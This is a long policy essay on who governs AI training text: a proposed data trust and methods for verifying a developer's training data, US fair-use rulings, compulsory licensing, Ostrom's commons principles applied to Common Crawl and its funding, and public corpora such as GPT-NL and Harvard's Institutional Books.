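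In experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, the tests detected invented checkpoints, as well as data that the developer falsely claimed to have used. They could not detect undeclared data, because the verifier did not know which documents to look for. Retraining did detect it, even when Choi and colleagues added only 5% computer code to one segment, but a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected. This is a serious gap for the trust, which most needs to catch undeclared data. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, and the developer has to show the verifier its data, code and parameters.

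*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most promising system so far. The software runs alongside training and records fingerprints of the data and parameters at every update. It links the records so that later changes are visible, and it repeats a random 1% of the updates. On models with up to 2.02 billion parameters, training with the software took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory. The software almost always detected added, removed and substituted data when the amount was large enough for a poisoning attack.

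If the software has a 1% chance of repeating each update, it has about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of 300 false updates (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), regardless of the length of the run. But the software runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify its protected core. A company that could save hundreds of millions of dollars in royalties would have a strong reason to try. Liu and Sharma also measured the software's performance on only two processors, so its performance in a large commercial run remains uncertain.

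Zero-knowledge proofs of training would not depend on protected software, but they are much slower. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 to 31 seconds of computing per training step, and the method covers only a small set of added parameters while the main model stays fixed. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take roughly 47 to 87 hours. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles far larger models by certifying the outcome of training instead of every step. It can support a claim about how well a model performs, but the trust needs to know which data was used to train the model.

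### Would developers need the trust?

The proposal's central premise is that developers cannot build the best models without the web, so a body that controls access to web data has bargaining power. The claim that developers need the web is reasonable, but the trust would not control access if scraping continued. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) notes that developers still scrape much of their training data. They could refuse the trust's terms and keep using Common Crawl's archive or their own crawlers.

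A developer would therefore pay only for what the trust offered beyond a free scrape. Chan and colleagues suggest that the trust could reduce the work of collecting and cleaning data, lower legal liability, and provide a certificate similar to a Fair Trade label. A small developer might welcome a well-documented corpus, but the companies with the most revenue to share are the best able to make their own. A label would help only if enough customers preferred certified models, which Chan and colleagues admit is uncertain. Private user data and national archives would be more attractive because developers cannot simply scrape them, but a developer that wanted these would have to give up everything it had collected elsewhere.

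Chan and colleagues expect that some regulation will be necessary. The law could require anyone training a commercial model on scraped data to get the trust's permission first. This would give the trust real bargaining power, though from the law rather than from its collection. Developers might move to countries with looser rules, a risk that *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* raises about any general requirement to obtain permission. A government could apply the rule to every model sold in the country, wherever it was trained, but the trust would then have to inspect the records of foreign developers.

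Synthetic data, which models generate, could weaken the trust further. Chan and colleagues cite early experiments in which feedback from a model made another model more helpful and less harmful than human feedback alone did, and others in which synthetic pretraining data gave a significant part of the benefit of human data. Chan and colleagues conclude that it may be best to set up the trust early, before human data loses its value. Developers may still need human text to train the models that generate synthetic data, but they can reuse text they already hold. A new trust would therefore have more influence over fresh material, such as news, than over old web pages.

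### US fair-use rulings

The trust could also sell protection from lawsuits, but this protection is valuable only if training without a licence is legally risky. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original work.

Two district court rulings in June 2025 favoured developers on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use of 13 authors' books highly transformative, meaning it served a new purpose. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), the authors lost on a record with no evidence of market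 harm. Both decisions depended on the facts before the court, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out, so authors with better evidence might win. The US Copyright Office had similarly reported in May 2025 that some training might be fair use and some might not.

*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion and that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The amount equals three years of the $500 million annual royalty, but it is a poor guide to what developers would pay the trust, because Judge Alsup had objected to the pirated library and not to the training. A developer could avoid that objection by buying its books.

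On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against the developer in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of Westlaw headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to frame the questions. The district court had found that Ross infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

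Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* "an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross used them for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. Ross's system returned passages from court opinions and generated no new text. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had noted that this distinguished the case from those against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that legal summaries involve relatively little creativity.

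Advocates disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, states his conclusion in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court damaged fair use. The facts favour a narrow reading, since most people who write web pages do not sell a product that competes so directly with a chatbot.

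One finding in the earlier district court ruling in the *Ross* case could help the trust. According to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a law professor's analysis, the court found that Ross had harmed Thomson Reuters' market for legal AI training data. If other courts count this kind of harm, a trust that sold licences for web data could make unlicensed scraping riskier by showing that such a market exists. The argument is somewhat circular, though, because a developer owes a licence fee only if it needed a licence.

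US courts had not settled the question by 5 November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). *AI and Copyrights* (CCIA, 2026), from a technology industry association that considers training fair use, identifies the combined lawsuits against OpenAI as the most important opportunity to settle it.

If developers win, the trust will have little legal protection to sell. If they lose, royalties will become much more attractive to them, as *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) predicts. But most web pages carry no licence, so their owners keep all rights, and the trust cannot license rights it does not hold. Chan and colleagues say that the trust "could be empowered" to license such pages, which would probably require legislation whichever side wins.

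### Capture by companies or governments

Trustees with power over such valuable data would face pressure from companies. Chan and colleagues warn that developers might lobby the government, corrupt board members or buy off people who hold data. They recommend strict rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of the board's funding and regular reviews by independent organisations.

A government might demand data for an intelligence agency's model, or make the trust remove politically inconvenient facts from the corpus. Such removals would be more harmful than under today's stewards, because a developer bound by the trust's terms could not restore the missing text from another source. Chan and colleagues would give the trust independence like a central bank's and let it keep part of the royalties so that it did not rely entirely on public money. But a trust funded partly by AI revenue has a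 financial interest in the growth of AI companies, and might hesitate to impose an audit that delayed a profitable model. A fixed budget, set by law for several years at a time, would reduce both the political and the financial pressure.

### Compulsory licensing

Under a compulsory licence, the law allows developers to use protected works and obliges them to pay. India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed one in a working paper published in December 2025. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had obtained lawfully, and the owner could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to rights holders. A committee appointed by the government would set the rates. The working paper sought public comments and did not change the law.

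This approach avoids several weaknesses of the trust. The law would require developers to pay, so nobody would have to persuade them to join. They could keep their own corpora, and the collecting body would not need to scrape the web. If the royalty depended only on revenue, which web pages a developer had trained on would matter little, so the body could collect the money without elaborate checks on training data. Those checks might still help to divide it fairly.

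*Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, proposes a system closer to the original trust. Data trusts or collecting societies would offer licences for a standard fee on fair and non-discriminatory terms. They might divide the royalties according to Data Shapley values, which estimate how much each item improves a model by comparing results with and without it across many combinations of the other data. Calculating these values exactly for billions of web pages is impractical, so any real scheme would need a rough approximation. The proposal would also require a machine-readable signal that declares whether developers may train on a work, and would make developers strictly liable for training without permission. Authors could therefore refuse permission, which India's plan would not allow.

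A compulsory licence looks easier to run than the trust if the main aim is to pay authors. But it would do less to improve training data, because developers would still decide what to collect and how to filter it. Chan and colleagues wanted a public body to make those decisions and to attach safety conditions to the data. Under compulsory licensing, a government would have to pursue those aims separately, for example by paying for safety data or regulating the models.

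## Commons rules applied to training corpora

A public trust and a compulsory licence both need a government to set them up. The people who produce and use a corpus could instead make its rules themselves, as farmers have long done with shared pastures and irrigation canals. The comparison is imperfect because grazing uses up grass, while copying a dataset leaves it intact.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

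In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture that anyone may use. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the income from it, while everyone shares the damage to the grass. Suppose ten herders use the pasture, and each extra cow earns its owner $100 but destroys grazing worth $300. The owner bears a tenth of that loss, $30, and gains $70 overall. The other nine face the same choice, and if all ten add a cow, each earns $100 but loses $300. Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons ruins everyone. On this view, only private ownership or government control can save the pasture.

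Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, replied that Hardin had described open access, in which anyone can use a resource and no rules limit what they take. Real commons usually have rules. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, irrigation systems and alpine pastures whose users governed themselves, in some cases for centuries. In 1990 she published eight principles that the long-lasting ones tended to share. In plain words, they are:

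1. Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to the work, money or materials they contribute.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help change them.
4. The users, or monitors who answer to them, check the state of the resource and how people use it.
5. Penalties for breaking the rules start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence.
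6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the users' right to organise themselves.
8. In a large system, small groups manage local matters within larger groups that manage shared ones.

Ostrom drew these principles from case studies, so they describe features that successful commons shared and do not guarantee success. Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy of AI governance combines the eight principles with five kinds of resource that people might hold in common: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests of models) and energy.

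### What developers can use up

Hardin's argument applies to the work of looking after a training corpus, though not to the text itself. Garrido-Merchán, following later work by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, points out that somebody has to host a dataset, document it, defend its licences and track where its contents came from. People and money devoted to one dataset are not available for another, and users can benefit from the work without contributing to it.

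Developers can also use up the capacity of other people's servers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, acknowledges in an article on Techdirt's *scraping* page that AI companies' crawlers can slow websites down or even take them offline, and that some sites cannot afford better equipment. A shared archive can reduce this burden. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 had trained on Common Crawl. If each of those roughly 30 models had needed its own crawl, websites would have had to serve their pages many more times.

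People's willingness to publish openly is harder to replace than a server, and the incentives affecting it closely resemble those of the herders. A developer who scrapes a newspaper gets the full benefit of the articles. If the newspaper responds by blocking crawlers, every other developer loses access, as do historians and search engines.

### Websites that restrict crawlers

The best-known measurement of this loss is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari, Lee and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets. The study traced changes in the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three corpora, including C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl. In a single year, new robots.txt rules had put more than 5% of all the text in C4 off limits to AI crawlers, and more than 28% of the text from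 its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

The gap between 5% and 28% matters most for the quality of training data. Abandoned pages rarely change their rules, so a crawler that obeys robots.txt keeps them but loses news sites and forums that people still maintain. The 45% figure for terms of service is less informative about what crawlers collect, because crawlers do not normally read those terms. The sites in the study were still publishing but had mostly become less willing to let machines copy their pages, which is an earlier and more reversible step than ceasing to publish.

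More recently, news publishers have begun to block the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library whose Wayback Machine shows old versions of web pages. They fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive's copies. Deck and Tameez (2026) checked news sites' robots.txt files for *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, an article in Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. In January 2026, 241 of the 1,167 news sites in a database, about a fifth, disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Archive. By May the total was 382, of which 342 were local.

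Part of this increase comes from a wider search, because Deck and Tameez checked more sites for the May count and added the Heritrix crawler to their list. They also counted sites that blocked a crawler name the Wayback Machine does not use, according to its director, Mark Graham, so some of the blocks may have no effect. The 342 sites also reflect fewer than 342 separate decisions, since many belong to five of the seven largest local newspaper companies in the country. In January, one company, USA Today Co., owned about 80% of the blocking sites. A few executives can therefore remove a large amount of local news from an archive, though they could restore it just as quickly.

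### Does blocking an archive stop AI companies?

EFF's Joe Mullin argues in Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) that publishers trying to stop AI are wrong to target the Archive, which does not build commercial AI systems. Its copies are often the only reliable evidence of how an article read before it was edited or deleted. Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles, in 249 languages. Mullin compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. The blocks can also harm reporting. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) quotes the editor of a New York newsletter who depends on archived stories from local papers that have closed.

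Publishers have reason to worry about AI companies repackaging their reporting without paying for it. Karl Bode, who wrote the second of these articles, considers the worry especially legitimate for small independent outlets. But no publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. The Archive limits bulk downloads, works with the internet company Cloudflare to monitor bots, and permits use only for scholarship and research. A developer could also scrape a newspaper's website directly.

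Mullin's argument is strong for the Internet Archive, because blocking it clearly harms the public and has little proven benefit. It is weaker for Common Crawl, which offers its whole archive for bulk download and which many developers have used. Blocking Common Crawl's crawler removes one easy source of a publisher's future articles, although developers can still collect them with their own crawlers. Researchers also lose access to those articles through the archive, because a site cannot use robots.txt to let researchers into the archive and keep AI developers out.

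### Open Future's principles and CC signals

A publisher could block a crawler, let it take everything, or allow copying on certain conditions. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024), written for the European think tank Open Future, proposes six principles for the stewards of data shared this last way. Tarkowski and Warso start from what they call the "Paradox of Open". Open sharing can weaken powerful companies, but it can also strengthen them, because the companies with the most computing power and customers gain the most from free material.

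Under their principles, a steward should share as much data as it can while keeping the restrictions that people's rights require, document where the data came from, and respect the choices of the people who created it or whom it describes. The steward should protect the commons, which includes fair pay for people who work on the data and some way for value to return to the commons. It should maintain quality by checking for bias and distinguishing human writing from synthetic text. A trusted institution should manage the data and involve the community in its decisions.

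Tarkowski and Warso favour different levels of openness for different datasets. They are content for anyone to reuse Wikipedia, but they also endorse UK Biobank, which gives researchers controlled access to medical data. Ostrom's principles assume a bounded group of users, while Tarkowski and Warso's also protect people outside that group, such as patients whose data is in a medical dataset. However, Ostrom derived her principles from institutions that had lasted, whereas few stewards have yet tried Tarkowski and Warso's design in full. One of their examples is Dolma, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. It is better evidence for their principle of transparency than for shared governance, because a research institute can document a corpus very well and still make every decision about it alone.

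In June 2025, Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the widely used CC copyright licences, introduced CC signals. The holder of a collection uses these to state, in a machine-readable notice, what it expects from AI developers in return for using the collection. Under all four draft signals, the holder asks for credit. Three of them add a second condition, which is either a contribution to the collection's upkeep, a contribution to the wider commons, or a requirement that the resulting AI system be open.

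The idea is close to Ostrom's second principle, since those who take from the commons also help to maintain it. A site that would otherwise block every AI crawler might allow them in return for credit and a share of its hosting costs. But a signal does not identify who has used the collection or secure any payment. A developer can also ignore it as easily as robots.txt, except where copyright or contract law gives the signal some force.

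A common standard would at least make such notices harder to overlook. The AIPREF group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a standard way to express preferences about AI. Skrenta (2026) reports in *Q2 2026 Update* that Common Crawl takes part in the group's discussions. EFF warns that some companies are trying to write their own business models into IETF standards. If they succeeded, another small group would set the rules.

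### Common Crawl and Ostrom's eight principles

Common Crawl is a good test of commons rules because so many models depend on it. Every crawl has a date and an index, so anyone can find out what it contains. The archive therefore has clear boundaries, but the community of its users does not, because anyone may download it.

How much users take from Common Crawl has no fixed relation to how much they contribute. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes an investigation by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic that names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon as companies that trained models on the archive. Of the six, only OpenAI and Anthropic appear among the donors in Common Crawl's tax returns for 2023 and 2024. Amazon provides free hosting, and Nvidia has contributed a dataset. Google and Meta are not listed as donors in either year, although they had the same access as everyone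 else.

Common Crawl's board makes the rules. Outsiders can suggest websites and comment on the opt-out registry, the public list of sites that have sent Common Crawl legal requests, but they cannot vote. Common Crawl's 2023 tax return lists three unpaid directors, who each gave about two hours a week: Gilad Elbaz, the entrepreneur who founded Common Crawl, Nova Spivack and Carl Malamud. The 2024 return, reproduced by Siviq, a website about non-profit finances, lists Elbaz as president and Eva Ho as a director, both unpaid, along with three paid officers. Neither return lists anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic. But directors are not elected, so publishers and researchers cannot vote out a director who ignores them.

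Outsiders do most of the monitoring. IIPC's *Common Crawl Foundation*, an entry in a directory of web archives, reports that more than 10,000 research papers had cited the data by 2024. Citations show how academics use the archive, but a company can download it, train a model and publish nothing. The Mozilla Foundation could therefore give only a minimum for the number of models that used it. Mozilla's researchers and Reisner have done much of the checking that Ostrom's monitors would do, but neither is accountable to the users or the writers.

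An irrigation association can warn, then fine, and finally cut off a farmer who takes too much water. Common Crawl has less power to enforce its terms of use, because a developer who breaks them already has a copy of the data. Even if Common Crawl refused to supply more, the developer could get much of the same text from a university's copy or a derived dataset.

Publishers who object can write to Common Crawl, which decides for itself how to respond. Its handling of removals is disputed, and dissatisfied publishers have to go to court or to the press. Neither is the quick, cheap forum for resolving disputes that Ostrom described.

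Common Crawl does better on Ostrom's seventh principle. The US tax authority has recognised it as a private operating foundation since 2009, and it runs its own affairs. As in her eighth principle, it is also part of a layered system, with its archive at the bottom, derived datasets above it and technical standards around both. But these layers do not govern one another, because Common Crawl and the makers of derived datasets each decide alone.

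### Money from AI companies

Until recently, Common Crawl depended on one family for funding. Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, which draws on tax filings, lists grants from the Elbaz Family Foundation that rose from $75,000 in 2020 to $500,000 in 2023. According to Grantable's annual figures, Common Crawl's total income and spending then grew much faster than these grants.

| Year | Income | Spending | Elbaz grant | Elbaz grant as a share of income |
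|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $451,447 | $170,140 | $450,000 | nearly 100% |
| 2023 | $1,297,813 | $600,149 | $500,000 | 39% |
| 2024 | $1,467,641 | $1,326,638 | $500,000 | 34% |

Much of the new money came from AI companies. Commoncrawl Foundation's 2023 tax return, *Return of Private Foundation*, lists gifts of $250,000 each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their combined $500,000 equaled the Elbaz grant and made up 39% of the year's donations. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $100,000, the search company DuckDuckGo $50,000 and the Allen Institute for AI $25,000. OpenAI and Anthropic gave again in 2024, when Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, joined them.

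In The Atlantic in November 2025, Reisner accused Common Crawl of opening a "back door" for AI companies to train on paywalled articles, and said it appeared to have lied to publishers about this. The article, titled "The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work", amounts to a charge of capture, meaning that an organisation with a public purpose has come to serve the companies that benefit from it.

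Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) called the article false and misleading and denied lying to anyone. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, Common Crawl replied that it discloses its donors, that the Elbaz foundation had provided almost all its financial support for more than 15 years, and that the AI companies' gifts were a small fraction of its operating needs. Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, told Reisner that the archive costs "millions of dollars" to run.

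This last part of the reply is hard to reconcile with the tax return. In 2023 the gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic equalled 83% of Common Crawl's spending. They could be a small fraction of its needs only if those needs include something missing from the return, most likely Amazon's free hosting of more than nine petabytes of data. But Amazon also develops AI models, and Reisner names it among the companies that trained on the archive. Counting the hosting would make Common Crawl look less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic but more dependent on the AI industry as a whole.

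Common Crawl had been giving its archive to everyone for about 15 years before OpenAI and Anthropic made these donations, so the money cannot explain that policy. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 on the archive in 2020. Since the donations began, Common Crawl has also published its opt-out registry and worked on standards for publishers' preferences, which an organisation captured by its donors would have less reason to do.

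The donations could still make the policy harder to change. Common Crawl paid its officers nothing in 2023, but in 2024 it paid its executive director $179,211 and its chief technology officer $173,283. The Elbaz grant covered only 38% of its spending that year. If the board considered charging large commercial users, or barring them from training on news articles, it would have to weigh the risk of losing donors on whom its staff now partly depend, even if no donor had told it what to do.

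Common Crawl is an open-access resource managed by a charity, not a governed commons in Ostrom's sense. Hardin's prediction does not automatically apply, since downloads do not deplete the archive, and open access has helped thousands of researchers who could not have run their own crawl. The danger is to the supply of new pages, which depends on publishers who have no say in the rules. Common Crawl could give them a say without restricting downloads, for example by letting publishers, researchers and developers each elect a director. It could also limit the share of its income that comes from any one industry. Graduated sanctions would be much harder to introduce, because Common Crawl would first have to identify its users.

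## Libraries and governments as holders of training text

Unlike Common Crawl, a national library or archive usually works under a public mandate. Taxpayers fund it, and legislators can change its rules. Public bodies also hold a great deal of text that web crawlers cannot collect.

### What public bodies have

Many countries have legal deposit laws, which require publishers to give the national library a copy of what they publish. The library therefore holds recent books and newspapers that anyone else would have to buy. But publishers and authors keep the copyright, so the library can't simply pass copies to AI developers. Libraries have also spent decades scanning older books, and anyone may reuse the text of those whose copyright has expired. Governments produce large quantities of laws, court rulings and council minutes, which they can often release under an open licence.

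Public bodies can most easily share text that is either old or official. EU copyright law also lets research organisations and libraries copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out of this use, though companies that mine the same works must respect opt-outs. A library might therefore be able to train a research model on text that it could not give to a commercial developer.

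| Steward | What it holds | Legal basis | Who decides | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Data Library | Links to more than 46,000 datasets | Mostly open licences | Each public body decides what to publish; a government team chooses what to feature | Not tracked |
| GPT-NL, Netherlands | About 36 billion tokens of Dutch text, plus English, German, Danish and computer code | Open licences and expired copyright; private agreements for a separate closed corpus | A state-funded research project | The GPT-NL model |
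| Institutional Data Initiative, Harvard | 983,004 books | Expired copyright, with extra terms of use | Harvard's libraries | Several open models |
| National Library of Norway | Newspapers and books | Government mandate and agreements with rights holders | The government, the library and rights holders | The library's own test models |
| Bodleian Libraries, Oxford | About 14 million printed items, only some of them scanned | Expired copyright for the scans it publishes | The library, with money from OpenAI for one project | None announced for the OpenAI-funded scans |

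Harvard is a private university, but its library holds the same kind of material as a national library and is the main American example.

### The UK National Data Library

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised a National Data Library that would bring together existing research programmes and help deliver data-driven public services. In government, it backed the project with more than £100 million. *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update from that January, also lists cutting-edge AI development among the uses of better public data.

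The service that opened was much smaller. James O'Malley, in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, describes it as a relaunch of data.gov.uk, the government's open data portal since 2010. Lanman and Panayotova (2026) explain in *The National Data Library* that the library links to data on public bodies' websites and holds none itself. The National Data Library (2026) roadmap, updated in October, rules out hosting data for now. It also rules out requiring public bodies to publish data or follow common standards.

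Government sources disagree about when the UK National Data Library opened. *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) gives June 2025, which is almost certainly a mistake for June 2026. *Developing the UK National Data Library for public benefit* (Worth, Gurumoorthy and Simperl, 2025) reported in June 2025 on a symposium about how to make the project succeed. The government set up the advisory group in September 2025 to help with the design, and in January 2026 it still described the library as something it would create. On launch day, 5 June 2026, O'Malley wrote about the library's change of name, and Wray covered the launch six days later in *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*.

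In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many datasets the library had made available to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long they typically waited for access. In UK Parliament's *Research* (2026), Stephanie Peacock replied for the government that the library had added more than 80 collection pages and listed over 46,000 other datasets, most of which anyone can download immediately. In a few cases the publisher has to grant a licence, and the government does not track those requests. Her reply gave neither of the figures Spencer had asked for. That is reasonable for an open portal, but it makes it impossible to tell whether any AI developer has used the library.

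The clearest improvement on data.gov.uk is that fewer links are broken. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service's *What's changing on data.gov.uk and why* (2026) reported that at least 25% of links led to error pages. Lanman and Panayotova describe a fuller test in June, which found possible errors in 89,217 of 250,260 links, or about 36%. Around half of these were clear failures, such as missing pages. The rest included slow servers and sites that block automated checks, so the true share of dead links was probably lower. By November the team had removed 60,818 links and repaired others, and about 7% were still broken.

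Removing a dead link saves users time but does not bring back the data. Often the data had disappeared because a council had merged with another or a hosting company had closed. LAION's lists of image addresses are also vulnerable to dead links. The National Archives keeps copies of many old government websites, so some of the lost government data can be recovered.

O'Malley thinks the government's biggest missed opportunity was not giving the library power over other departments. In the early 2010s, the Government Digital Service could refuse any department's digital spending and used this power to impose common rules. Ian Murray, then the responsible minister, told O'Malley that the library would rely on "more carrot than stick". The expert advisory group, which could not make decisions, ended in September 2026. The Government Chief Data Officer in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media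 and Sport is now responsible for the library.

The library has so far done little for anyone who wants to train a language model. At launch it offered only non-personal, aggregated data such as traffic levels, according to the government press release *Faster support for children to get school ready*. This data is useful to planners and researchers, but language models learn from long passages of writing.

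DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026) announced a separate pilot with the National Archives to explore how to prepare official legal records for AI systems that advise small businesses. The team tried the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to consult outside data while it answers a question. Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) reports early evidence that this significantly improved the answers. Consulting legal records has an advantage over training on them, because the government can correct a record once and every later answer can use the new version.

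### GPT-NL

The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs funds a corpus as well as a model through the GPT-NL project. TNO, a research organisation, runs the project with SURF, which provides computing for Dutch universities, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) describes the part of the training text that anyone can download. It contains about 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 48 billion mainly of German and Danish, and 232 billion of computer code. Dutch makes up only about 7% of the total, although the Dutch collections are the project's main contribution.

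| Source of the Dutch text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Council documents | 14.1 | 39% |
| Official announcements and other government documents | 5.4 | 15% |
| Parliament and the courts | 3.6 | 10% |
| The national library and archives | 4.1 | 11% |
| Translated YouTube transcripts and sentences generated from Wikidata | 7.5 | 21% |
| Other | 1.7 | 5% |

Most of the new text came from public bodies that agreed to work with the project. Councils, courts, parliament and government departments supplied nearly two-thirds of the Dutch tokens. A crawler could have found some of these documents, but the project also obtained scans from archives and converted one archive's scans to text itself. The corpus contains much more formal Dutch than informal Dutch. Van Oort and colleagues warn that many court rulings share the same headings and stock phrases.

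The project accepts only text that is out of copyright or whose licence requires no more than credit to the author. Van Oort and colleagues reason that a court might treat a model as an adapted version of its training data, so they exclude text whose licence forbids adaptations or commercial use. For the same reason, they exclude text under "share-alike" licences, including Wikipedia, because those licences require adapted works to carry the same terms.

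As a partial replacement, the project used Wikidata, a free database of facts. A program turned entries into simple Dutch sentences, and a language model then rewrote them to sound more natural. Van Oort and colleagues admit that the results remained worse than human writing. Legal caution therefore lowered the quality of the text, since Wikipedia already contains well-written articles on many of the same subjects.

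The project's partners searched seven Common Crawl crawls for web pages with a Creative Commons licence and found about 2.8 billion tokens in Dutch. But a licence notice at the foot of a page may apply only to the page's icons, so the project kept pages only where the notice was in a reliable position and someone had checked the website by hand. This left 37 million words, less than 2% of the Dutch text found.

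A data team examined samples from each collection and rated its risks, including harmful language and personal information. The team could reject a collection, and the project generally planned to repeat riskier ones less often during training. Users of the corpus also get the ratings, so they can make different choices. Most makers of derived datasets are less open about their editorial decisions. However, van Oort and colleagues did not test whether the ratings made a model safer. They also checked only 100 documents for personal data that the removal process had missed. They found none, but a sample that small can't rule out missed details in up to about 3% of documents.

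The public corpus contains little recent information about the world, so GPT-NL obtained about 25 billion more Dutch tokens through agreements with a national consortium of news publishers and other partners. The project releases only a description of this text, and van Oort and colleagues do not state what the publishers receive in return. About 41% of the Dutch text behind the model is therefore unavailable to anyone else, and it probably includes most of the recent news. A model trained on the public part alone would contain much more information about council meetings than about current events.

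India's government faces a similar shortage of text, but in many more languages. Its Bhashini programme gathers speech and text to build translation tools for Indian languages, and its AIKosh portal offers datasets and models to developers.

### Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative

In June 2025 the Institutional Data Initiative, part of the Harvard Law School Library, released the text of 983,004 books. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, report that the text totals 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. Google had scanned the books from Harvard Library's collection under an agreement that began in 2006. The initiative relied on a database kept by HathiTrust, a shared digital library, to decide which books were out of copyright.

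Harvard first had to retrieve the scans of its own books from Google's servers. Its initiative wrote software to request them, which took at least 15 days. It could not retrieve 70,922 of the 1,075,899 volumes that Google listed, possibly because some had never been scanned. Harvard Law School's *Food for AI thought and the library initiative improving AI's digital diet* describes months of work with Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology firms before the release.

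A library that lets a company scan its collection may have to accept limits on how the scans are used. HathiTrust's *Requesting and Using Research Datasets* explains that researchers who obtain Google's scans through HathiTrust may use them only for scholarship and never commercially. Someone authorized to sign contracts for the researcher's institution must also accept an agreement with Google.

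Harvard's release was open to more people but still had conditions. Users had to give their contact details and agree to noncommercial use, even though the books were out of copyright. The initiative published all the catalogue data but held back the page images, which it offered to share with researchers and libraries on request. Greg Leppert, its executive director, told a Wikimedia mailing list that the terms were a temporary experiment. They were meant to favour open and noncommercial projects while winning support from companies, and the initiative eventually aimed to release everything, including the scans, under more traditional open terms.

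Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI had already provided some of that support through "unrestricted gifts" to the initiative. It quotes Aristana Scourtas, a research manager at the library, as saying that the library wanted to move some power back to libraries and similar institutions. Temporary restrictions could help because they give a library something to offer companies. Their effect is limited, though, since a company can scan another copy of an old book without accepting Harvard's terms.

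Harvard Law School counts more than 45,000 downloads of the dataset, and Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, name three models trained on it. TypewriterLM, trained on English from before 1913, took 97.7% of its 54 billion training tokens from the dataset. Talkie-1930 is a similar model trained on text from before 1931. K2-V2, an open reasoning model, used the books as examples of long documents in a later stage of training.

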